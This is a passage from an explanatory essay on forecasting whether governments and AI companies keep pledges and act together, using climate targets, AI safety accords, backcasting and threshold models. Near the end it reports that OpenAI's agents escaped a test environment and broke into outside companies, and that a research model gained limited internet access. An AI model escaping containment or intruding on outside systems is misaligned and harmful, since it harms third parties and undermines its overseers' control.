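| Follow a path worked back from the goal | Below 1.5°C, after a peak near 1.7°C | About an even chance of 1.5°C or less, after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C |

Only the differences within a column mean much, because UNEP and the IEA use different models and definitions. UNEP estimates that keeping every promise would avoid 0.7°C of warming, mostly through distant net-zero targets rather than nearer-term pledges. In the IEA's current-policies scenario, carbon dioxide emissions stay around 38 billion tonnes a year until 2050. Announced policies could lower them to 30 billion, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite selon le dernier rapport*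 (2026).

For a single pledge, a forecaster can calculate the share of the promised change that policy would deliver. The hosts of the 2026 UN climate summit asked countries to raise electricity's share of the energy that consumers use from 23% in 2025 to 35% by 2035. The IEA expects the share to reach 29% under stated policies, half of the 12-point increase, and 28% under current policies, about two-fifths of it.

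The gap between pledges and action can shrink without anyone doing more. The gap between the pledges UNEP tracks and current policies appeared to narrow in 2026, but Mail & Guardian reports that this was largely because UNEP stopped counting the United States' pledge after the country left the Paris Agreement. UNEP also measured the distance to the 1.5°C goal against a new path, which starts cutting emissions in 2025 and temporarily overshoots the target. The 2035 gap is 16 billion tonnes against that path, but would have been 25 billion against the old one, which started in 2020, according to the UNEP text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Likewise, if an AI company withdrew a promise it was already breaking, the industry's record of keeping its promises would appear to improve.

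The choice of which scenarios to publish can become political. The IEA dropped its current-policies scenario in 2020, citing the turmoil of the pandemic, and restored it in 2025. Critics such as the advocacy group NCEA, in *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, complained that every IEA forecast in between had assumed countries would meet various goals, which produced an early peak in oil demand. The restored scenario has no peak before 2050. The Institute for Energy Research, another critic of the agency, pointed out that the 2025 outlook left announced pledges out of its main scenarios. Readers need both a current-policies scenario and one that assumes pledges are met, because the difference between them measures how much the forecast depends on governments keeping their promises.

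Current policies aren't necessarily the best forecast either. UNEP finds that since the Paris Agreement of 2015, solar and wind power have continually outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than predicted ten years ago. Its projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Projected warming under countries' pledges, however, rose from 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C a year later, which the co-author Anne Olhoff attributed to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

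### Working backwards from a goal

Net-zero scenarios use a method called backcasting, which the Canadian researcher John Robinson named in 1982 in work on energy policy. The analyst chooses a desirable end point and states the constraints, then describes the present system and the outside conditions, such as population, that policy won't change. She works back from the end point to find what has to happen by when, and examines the side effects. The result shows whether the goal is feasible and what it would require. Robinson did not intend it to show how likely anyone is to reach the goal.

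UNEP's path to 1.5°C, for example, requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, or 5.8% a year at a constant rate. The pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%, or 1.2% to 1.6% a year. If emissions stayed level until 2027, they would then have to fall by 7.2% a year to reach the same 2035 target. A backcast therefore becomes harder to achieve with each year of inaction, and eventually forecasters stop using it. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* generally excludes the 1.5°C scenarios published in 2025 because it finds no plausible path in them.

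The same separation works for AI. The table applies it to outside audits of the most advanced models.

| What the forecaster counts | What outside auditing looks like |
|---|---|
| Present law and practice | Companies mostly choose their evaluators and decide what those evaluators may publish |
| Also plans she expects actors to carry out | Several companies hire auditors, some of whom get limited access |
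| Every promise, kept in full and on time | Six American companies have auditors by the end of 2026, and others open their models to qualified outsiders |
| Whatever the goal requires | Every leading developer, including those in China, passes an audit before training a stronger model |

The second row is closest to an unconditional forecast, and only it requires judging which promises are real. The other rows are still worth including because readers told only that "the companies have agreed to audits" tend to picture the third row, or even the fourth.

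### OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher

In October 2025, on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, as TechCrunch reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. Journalists described the announcement differently. The Information reported a "very specific prediction" by the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, while AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) called it a promise. OpenAI later called the intern a goal, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. A forecaster should record the exact wording, because a company that misses a target has broken its word only if it promised to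 meet it.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first target. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result itself.

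Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many of them the agents could replace. OpenAI also found that its agents had become more successful at harder tasks, although over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range needed human intervention at least once.

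OpenAI probably met its target on time by its own definition, which allows for human direction. Anthropic's figures for the same month make this more plausible, since Claude was already leading about a quarter of that company's research and development. But OpenAI's definition was a convenient one, because six months earlier AI Productivity had described the goal as a system that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. The evidence that OpenAI met that standard is much weaker.

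The 2028 target is a full researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. In OpenAI's data, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced. Backcasting gives a rough idea of the pace required. If the intern handles three-day tasks and a full researcher would handle projects of 120 working days, or about six months, task length must grow 40-fold, which takes 5.3 doublings. With 18 months between the two dates, each doubling could take only 3.4 months. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for software tasks from 2019 to 2025, the system would handle tasks of only about 18 working days by March 2028.

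Both task lengths are assumptions, and the ability to complete longer tasks doesn't guarantee better research questions. But the forecaster can use the calculation to check progress before the deadline. If OpenAI is on course in June 2027, halfway between the dates, its agents should be finishing projects of about 19 working days.

### Will companies build what they say they will build?

*AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, is based on the expectation that the companies which say they are trying to build AI smarter than people will "probably" manage it within 1 to 10 years.

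AI companies' stated goal of building human-level AI is strong evidence that they intend to build it, because they are spending enormous sums on it and the market rewards each step. It is weaker evidence that they can, and past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive have a bad record. Any claim about timing therefore needs independent support from trends in capability, computing power and automated research.

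AI Futures Project believes AI companies when they talk about building superintelligence, but not when they suggest that they will work out how to control it along the way. Spending and market incentives give some grounds for this distinction. The companies have put far more money into capability than into control, and delay hurts them in the market more reliably than weak safety work does.

"Probably" also depends on what governments do. If the ten years run from 2026, a deal that delayed superintelligence until 2040 would make the premise false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a delay that long and a 75% chance that companies succeed in time without one. The overall chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. If the chance of the delay were 45%, the overall chance would fall to 41%, and "probably" would be wrong without any change in the technology. AI Futures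 Project must hold some view on how likely such a delay is, since it doesn't expect governments to adopt its plan.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models internally, have a separate team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee the whole process. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

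The AI accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration agreed on the first ones. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement, which does not use the same verb throughout.

| What the companies will do | By | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" |
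| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a date. But a president has informal ways to punish companies that embarrass him, so breaking the promise would still carry some risk. The companies also gain from signing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the accord should give people more confidence in the technology (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026), and a voluntary system may weaken the case for a compulsory one.

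The first deadline will be easy to meet. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could hire a consultancy, give it little access and still comply. A forecaster should therefore estimate more than whether the company complies. To illustrate, she might give a typical signatory a 90% chance of announcing an auditor by 31 December, a 50% chance that the auditor has examined an unreleased model by mid-2027, and a 15% chance that the auditor has published a serious criticism by then. Most of the accord's value for safety depends on the second and third outcomes. If a company misses the first deadline, the forecaster should sharply lower her other two estimates.

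The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, covers more ground and is less definite. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, along with ten companies listed in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Developers promised to disclose known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, and to set up ways to shut those systems down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The official French summary contained no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University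 of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments did not sign the declaration, and neither did Google or Meta. Because signing commits the parties to little, these absences should count for more than the signatures do. They need careful interpretation, though, because Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier. The two companies therefore don't object to every voluntary pledge, and may have wanted to avoid a foreign one that their own government had not joined. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the declaration.

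### Goals that fulfil themselves and goals that slip

Setting a public date for a goal can make the goal more likely to be met. AI Productivity, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI refocused its whole research operation on building an automated researcher and moved resources to it. Suppliers and recruits can also plan around a public date, as chipmakers once planned around Moore's Law. Rivals may hurry in response, so OpenAI's target could lead to earlier automated research even at companies that never announced a target.

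Other goals slip when meeting them becomes a burden. By the end of September 2025, only 64 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted or announced pledges for 2035, and countries were not on track to meet even their pledges for 2030, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*. Anthropic missed its own deadline for defining its fourth level of safety measures, and OpenAI disbanded its superintelligence team within a year. In these cases, keeping the promise would have burdened the actor and mostly benefited others, whereas OpenAI's intern helps OpenAI. A handful of cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a goal is more credible when the actor that set it gains from meeting it.

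A forecaster can allow for delays by multiplying the announced period by the ratio of actual to announced time on the actor's similar past goals. In October 2025, OpenAI gave itself 29 months to build a full AI researcher. If comparable projects had taken one and a half times as long as announced (an invented ratio), the date would move from March 2028 to about June 2029. The right ratio is very uncertain because OpenAI has reported only one result from this programme so far, which it reported on time.

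OpenAI also says that it will slow or stop development whenever it can't make a system safe enough, which could delay its first aim. In the summer of 2026 it paused some training for two weeks. On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it allowed work on Astra only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Other models received about 85% of the computing power that Astra-class models lost, and the total hardly changed. Forecasters should therefore check whether a company's promise to slow down covers one model or all of its research.

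## Estimating whether a group will act together

Collective decisions are harder to predict than decisions a company can make without anyone else's consent, such as when OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. A forecaster can break a collective decision into steps, look for evidence on each step, and compare the result with past agreements and with simulations.

### Breaking the decision into steps

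An agreement between governments depends on a series of events. The issue has to reach the agenda, and each party whose consent is necessary has to prefer an agreement to carrying on without one. The parties then need terms they can verify, and they have to sign and comply. The chance that all of this happens is

P(all) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × …

where each factor is the chance of one step given that every earlier step has happened.

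The table applies this to an American–Chinese limit on training the most advanced AI, signed by the end of 2030. All the figures are invented. The forecaster gives a 25% chance of a serious AI incident before then, and thinks such an incident would make every step more likely.

| Step | Taken alone | With an incident | Without one | Given all earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits reach the agenda | 60% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
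| American government prefers a deal | 50% | 80% | 40% | 55% |
| Chinese government prefers a deal | 50% | 80% | 40% | 62% |
| Both can verify the terms | 50% | 65% | 45% | 59% |
| Both sign | 60% | 90% | 50% | 81% |
| Both comply | 70% | 85% | 65% | 82% |
| All six | 3% | 29% | 1% | 8% |

Multiplying the "taken alone" figures gives 3%, which would be right only if the steps were independent, but one incident would change the odds of all six. If the steps are independent within each branch, the correct figure is 0.25 × 28.6% + 0.75 × 1.2%, or about 8%. The last column gives the same result. By the time both governments want a verifiable deal, an incident has probably happened, so they are much more likely to sign than the 60% in the first column suggests.

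A shock can also make one step more likely and another less likely. If Chinese hackers used AI to shut down an American power grid, Americans might want limits on AI more but be less confident that China would comply with them. Multiplying the separate estimates could then give too high a figure.

The estimate also depends on the number of steps. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and twelve give 7%. People seldom write 98% for a step, even when it is nearly certain, so their estimates tend to fall as they divide the decision more finely. They can also forget other routes to the same outcome. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 with no system of inspection, so a forecaster who treated inspection as a necessary step would have ruled out the treaty. The Soviet Union then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which is a good reason to estimate signature and compliance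 separately.

### What each party wants

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) models the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, although all would prefer a shared slowdown to a race. The companies may instead be in an assurance game, where each would rather slow down if it trusted the others to do the same.

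Suppose a company assigns a value of 4 to a shared slowdown, 3 to racing while its rival slows, 2 to a race in which neither slows, and 0 to slowing alone. If q is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so slowing is better when q is above two-thirds. If the company instead assigns 5 to racing while its rival slows, racing is better at every q. Inspections that reassure the company that its rival will slow could produce a slowdown in the first case, but in the second case a slowdown would also require a penalty for racing.

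Some of what the companies' staff have said fits the assurance game. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, signed the statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories wrote of strong competitive pressure against slowing down alone. People who only wanted to race would have little reason to ask for such tools, though they might still see some advantage in appearing responsible.

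The governments sound less willing. Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown outright. Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ* reports that the state newspaper China Daily treated the American calls for restraint as a reaction to Chinese competition, and argued that no global safety system could be complete without China. These remarks don't rule out a deal that binds both sides, but neither government has shown that it would accept one.

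Which parties need to join a slowdown depends on how long it is meant to last. Amodei wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Their lead over smaller developers sets a similar limit. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that the institute's model was about six months behind the leaders. The leaders could slow down for three months without the institute, but they would need its cooperation for a one-year halt. Bellamy objects that a freeze would hand the market to whoever is ahead today.

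Courts can also undo an agreement between companies. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies made an illegal deal to slow development, which reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Amodei had acknowledged the antitrust risk and hoped for a government exemption, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. If a forecast depends on a chain of events that ends in a private agreement, the forecaster should include the chance that a court undoes it, unless a government has permitted the agreement.

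### Choosing past cases

Forecasters can check the chain against a base rate, the share of similar past cases that ended in a given way, but it is hard to decide which cases are similar.

| Subject | Talks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | 1946–1949 | No agreement |
| Nuclear tests except underground | 1958–1963 | Treaty still in force |
| Biological weapons | 1968–1972 | Treaty in force, but the Soviet Union broke it |
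| Intermediate-range missiles | 1981–1987 | Both sides destroyed their missiles; the US withdrew in 2019 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1982–1987 | Every UN member joined and production nearly ended |
| All nuclear tests | 1994–1996 | Treaty signed but never in force |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013– | Drafting about to begin |

Of the seven attempts, five (71%) produced a signed treaty, four (57%) produced a treaty that took effect, and two (29%) produced one that is still in force without a major breach or withdrawal by a leading party. The list is short and leans towards famous cases, so none of these percentages deserves much weight. The success rate also depends heavily on whether "success" means signing a treaty or having it last.

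Countries had practical reasons to join the Montreal Protocol, the ozone agreement that optimists about AI often cite. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for the substances it banned, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A country that stops training more powerful AI has no obvious substitute for the military and economic advantages it gives up. Nuclear arms control is a closer comparison because the stakes and the rivalry between the parties are more similar, but missiles are easier to count than improvements in software.

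The autonomous-weapons talks are the precedent closest to AI in technology. Governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules, after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and it is not yet settled whether it will be binding. The United States wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. This is discouraging for a broad AI treaty, but less so for an agreement between two presidents, who would not need a whole UN conference to consent.

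A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a record of failure into a rough forecast. If negotiators have gone T years without an agreement, and the forecaster began with no idea of the yearly chance of one, then

P(agreement within k years) = k / (T + k + 1)

For autonomous weapons, with T = 13 and k = 5, the rule gives 5/19, or 26%. The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. After two full years without an agreement on limits, the same rule gives a 5/8, or 63%, chance of one within five years. That is far too high to believe, and it is almost entirely due to the short record. The rule is nearly worthless for new negotiations like this one, though it is useful for old ones.

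Research moratoria are another example, with mixed results. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and researchers broadly complied until they agreed on guidelines the next year. In 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that made bird flu more transmissible, and it lasted about a year. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called the clinical editing of human embryos irresponsible, but three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

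The two pauses that held involved small communities with common funders and little money at stake. AI companies have much more to lose. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. The letter gathered over 25,000 signatures in five weeks, but no leading company paused. These cases make short voluntary pauses plausible, particularly after an alarming result, but give little reason to forecast a pause lasting years.

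### Acting out the conflict

Forecasters can also ask people to role-play the parties to a conflict. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared this method with expert judgement on six real conflicts, most of them disguised, by asking which decision from a list the parties had made. The 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts, 290 other people using only their own judgement made 207, and 933 people acting out the conflicts produced 158. The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the people using unaided judgement 28%.

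Critics suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. Green looked through published work to see which kinds game theorists preferred, and added a pay grievance, a telephone company takeover and a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines these with five of the six earlier conflicts and omits the other because it involved no interaction between parties.

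| Method | Right across eight conflicts | Right on the Euphrates dispute | Conflicts where the most common forecast was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% | 33% | – |
| Students' unaided judgement | 31% | 51% | – |
| Game theorists | 31% | 75% | 3 of 8 |
| Students role-playing | 62% | 90% | 7 of 8 |

Role-players' forecasts were more accurate than game theorists' on every conflict. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and practitioners had expected game theorists to be right half the time and role-players 40% of the time. Game theorists with under five years in the field were right more often (38%) than those with more experience (29%). Green's related study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, found that experts relying on unaided judgement did little better than novices, and that neither group did much better than guessing. Green's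 thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports 45% accuracy for structured analogies, in which people list similar past conflicts and compare them systematically with the present one. That is a reason for someone who can't organise a role-play to compare past cases formally.

Green's findings warrant caution. The game theorists seem not to have built formal models, so he tested their judgement and not the theory itself. Eight conflicts is a small sample. He also compiled most of the lists of options after the conflicts had ended, whereas nobody forecasting an AI treaty has a complete list of possible outcomes. Armstrong argued in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* that biases in the 2002 design had favoured the game theorists, and that role-playing's real advantage was therefore probably larger. Armstrong had supplied several of the conflicts and worked with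 Green, so he was not a neutral critic, but no result in either study contradicts him.

A role-play should adjust a forecast, not replace it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a role-play would end in agreement in 60% of the cases where the real parties go on to agree, and in 20% of the cases where they don't. If a forecaster starts at 8%, an agreement in the role-play raises her estimate to about 21%. Ten runs of the same script are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because a mistake in the script would affect all of them.

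### Tabletop exercises on AI

Researchers have applied similar methods to AI, including tabletop exercises in which players take the roles of governments and companies while organisers announce new capabilities and crises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but often found them hard to maintain.

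Exercises like these are a good source of steps and branches for a forecast because they can reveal developments that an analyst at a desk would miss. For example, a company might appeal to one government for protection from another, or an agreement might fail because nobody has the authority to inspect a data centre.

Role-playing games can't yet supply probabilities. Green could score his forecasts because he knew how the conflicts had ended, but nobody can yet score a game about 2030. The organisers decide how fast AI improves and whether inspections work, and those decisions may settle the result before anyone plays. Players also compress months of bargaining into an afternoon, and people who volunteer for an exercise on AI risk may take the risk more seriously than the officials they represent. If 30 of 40 games end in a treaty, that doesn't mean a real treaty has a 75% chance.

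People can find even a good simulation hard to accept. In 1999 Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of rival generators in a newly divided market. The executives ignored the simulated behaviour because it was so different from what they thought competitors would or should do. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". This is one anecdote, told after the outcome was known, but it suggests asking players why they made a surprising move before discarding the result.

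### When each actor waits for the others

Role-plays suit a few parties in negotiation. In other collective decisions, each actor watches how many others have moved before moving itself. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled these decisions by giving every person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. (These are not capability thresholds.) If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share acting at time t, then

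r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The process stops when the share no longer changes.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If we replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, only one person riots, even though the attitudes in the crowd are almost the same.

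The same thing can happen when five AI companies decide whether to slow down. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, all five slow. If the second company instead needs to see two others slow first, the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and only the first company slows. A forecaster who thinks both patterns equally likely should put a 50% chance on five companies slowing and a 50% chance on one, rather than forecast the average of three, which neither pattern produces.

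Real people don't follow thresholds so strictly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each member of the group a small chance of acting before the threshold is reached, or of failing to act after it. They found that this made the group's behaviour more predictable, because a stray decision can keep the process going where a gap in the thresholds would otherwise stop it. With the higher of their two main noise levels, each of the two companies waiting for a second mover would have about a 12% chance of joining in any round. At least one would join within five rounds about 72% of the time if the first company kept going, but in their model the first company also has a 12% chance of giving up in each round.

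*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on 12 September 2026, and that Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. These endorsements might have surprised a forecaster who had concluded in August that the other companies opposed slowing down, after OpenAI slowed some of its training and Anthropic said it did not need to do the same (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

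All four men were under pressure from the same public alarm and the same members of Congress, so the sequence may not have been a cascade, though it looks like one. A company gives up much less by endorsing an essay than by stopping a training run, so the men's thresholds for stopping are probably higher. Berkowitz points out that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. If a company promised a specific delay on the condition that two named rivals accept it too, that would be evidence about its threshold for action.

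### What forecasters expected in 2023

Forecasters have been estimating the chances of cooperation on AI for several years. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for about 20 experts and experienced forecasters. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median answers, which came from an average of only five or six people per question. The deadlines for several of the questions have now passed or are close.

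| Event and deadline | Median forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the largest labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% | Disputable |
| US requires reports on large training runs, by 2026 | 15% | Arguably happened, then reversed |
| US restricts computing power for training, by 2027 | 15% | Has not happened |
| Altman publicly opposes racing, by 2025 | About 25% | Endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 |
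| American president publicly opposes racing, by 2025 | 8.5% | Did not happen |
| US and China sign a treaty on transparency over large training runs, by 2030 | 16% | Open |

The participants were broadly right to be pessimistic about formal limits. Their clearest miss was the reporting requirement, which President Biden imposed by executive order in October 2023, about five months after Aldred published the forecasts, and Trump revoked in January 2025. If nothing changes before the end of the year, the average Brier score on the table's four clearest questions (all but the first and the last) will be 0.20 if the order counts as a yes, which is not much better than always saying 50%, and 0.03 if it counts as a no.

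The labs question shows that a collective promise can be hard to score. Four chief executives and founders supported a slower pace on the same day, but they did so separately and set no terms. The White House Accord sets no limit on what its signatories build. Anyone writing such a question should specify whether separate statements count and what a company must give up to qualify.

The answers also have to be consistent with each other. A treaty limiting what the two countries may train would almost certainly require some transparency, so anyone who accepts the 16% should give limits by 2030 a lower probability. The 8% from the invented chain is lower, but the workshop participants' answers may be inconsistent. They put the chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first and 10% if not. If the 15% for 2027 refers to the same limits,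 these answers are consistent only if participants put the chance of a catastrophe by 2025 at 25% or less.

### What OpenAI's pauses and the bills in Congress add

OpenAI first paused training after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and estimated that its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained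 limited internet access.

The pauses are some evidence that a leading company will accept some delay when its own systems cause trouble. They are weak evidence about whether companies would slow down together, because OpenAI didn't need another company's agreement to pause and chose when to resume. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the first pause looked genuine but expected its length to depend on market pressure. Since both pauses were short, a forecaster can reasonably raise her probability of another two-week pause by a lot while barely changing her probability of a year-long one.

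Congress has also reacted. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, from Lori Trahan, Adam Schiff and the sponsors of the draft SAFE AI Act, that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Only a few percent of the bills introduced in a typical Congress pass, and the current Congress ends in early January, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills. The president's support is also close to necessary, because overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The proposals do show that limits have reached the agenda, but that is only the first of six steps in the invented chain.

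### Underrating and overrating the response to danger

People often predict disasters that others then prevent. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) uses "sleepwalk bias" to mean underestimating how hard people will work to avoid a bad outcome. His examples include predictions of resource shortages and of computer failures at the turn of the millennium. He suggests that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and because speakers don't clearly distinguish a prediction ("this will happen") from a warning ("this will happen unless we act").

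Commenters on Schubert's essay cited the First World War, the shortage of lifeboats on the Titanic and the financial crisis of 2008 as cases where people failed to act in time. Schubert answered that he had never said people always act in time, only that observers, on average, overestimate how often people fail to. Neither side had a representative sample of warnings, and one commenter noted that it would be hard to collect one.

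His list of circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely is more useful than the average. It covers dangers that arrive too fast, are hard to observe or go unnoticed by voters, problems that are technically harder than people expected, and conflicts or free-riding between the actors. AI research is speeding up, companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, and the two leading countries are rivals, but voters have noticed the danger. A forecaster who knows about sleepwalk bias should therefore expect an energetic response to AI risk, but not necessarily an effective joint one.

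The opposite error is to assume that a warning will produce action. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Before the 1957 launch, Americans knew about Soviet science but were not very concerned. By 1959, the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Governments seem to respond more to shocks than to forecasts. But a government can fund its own scientists without a rival's agreement, and Sputnik intensified competition with the Soviet Union.

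Another post on the forum, *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, quotes a scenario by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn in which a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and the public forgets within days. Schubert found this implausible and expected people to be far more alarmed. The events of 2026 nearly tested this disagreement, and Schubert was mostly right about the alarm. A week after OpenAI disclosed the July break-ins, employees across the industry published their statement. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called such incidents "a warning shot to us all". But by early December no federal law limited frontier training, and no two companies had announced a joint pause.

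Forecasters should estimate separately how a group will react and how effective that reaction will be. On Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 22 forecasters gave a 69% chance that the policy response would be insufficient even after so many deaths.

The result of the invented chain depends heavily on this judgement. Under its assumptions, an incident raises the chance of a lasting agreement from 1.2% to 28.6%, a factor of 24, because six modest increases multiply. The workshop participants thought a catastrophe would only triple the chance of American limits on computing power, which China would not have to sign. If an incident tripled the 1.2%, the overall probability of the agreement would be 1.8% instead of 8%.

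## Writing scenarios that branch at decisions

Once a forecaster has found her choice points, roughly dated them and assessed the actors, she can write out what would follow from each option. A written scenario shows how one decision changes the options at the next, which a list of probabilities can't do. For example, if a company releases a model in 2027 for anyone to download, no government can decide in 2028 to restrict who has it.

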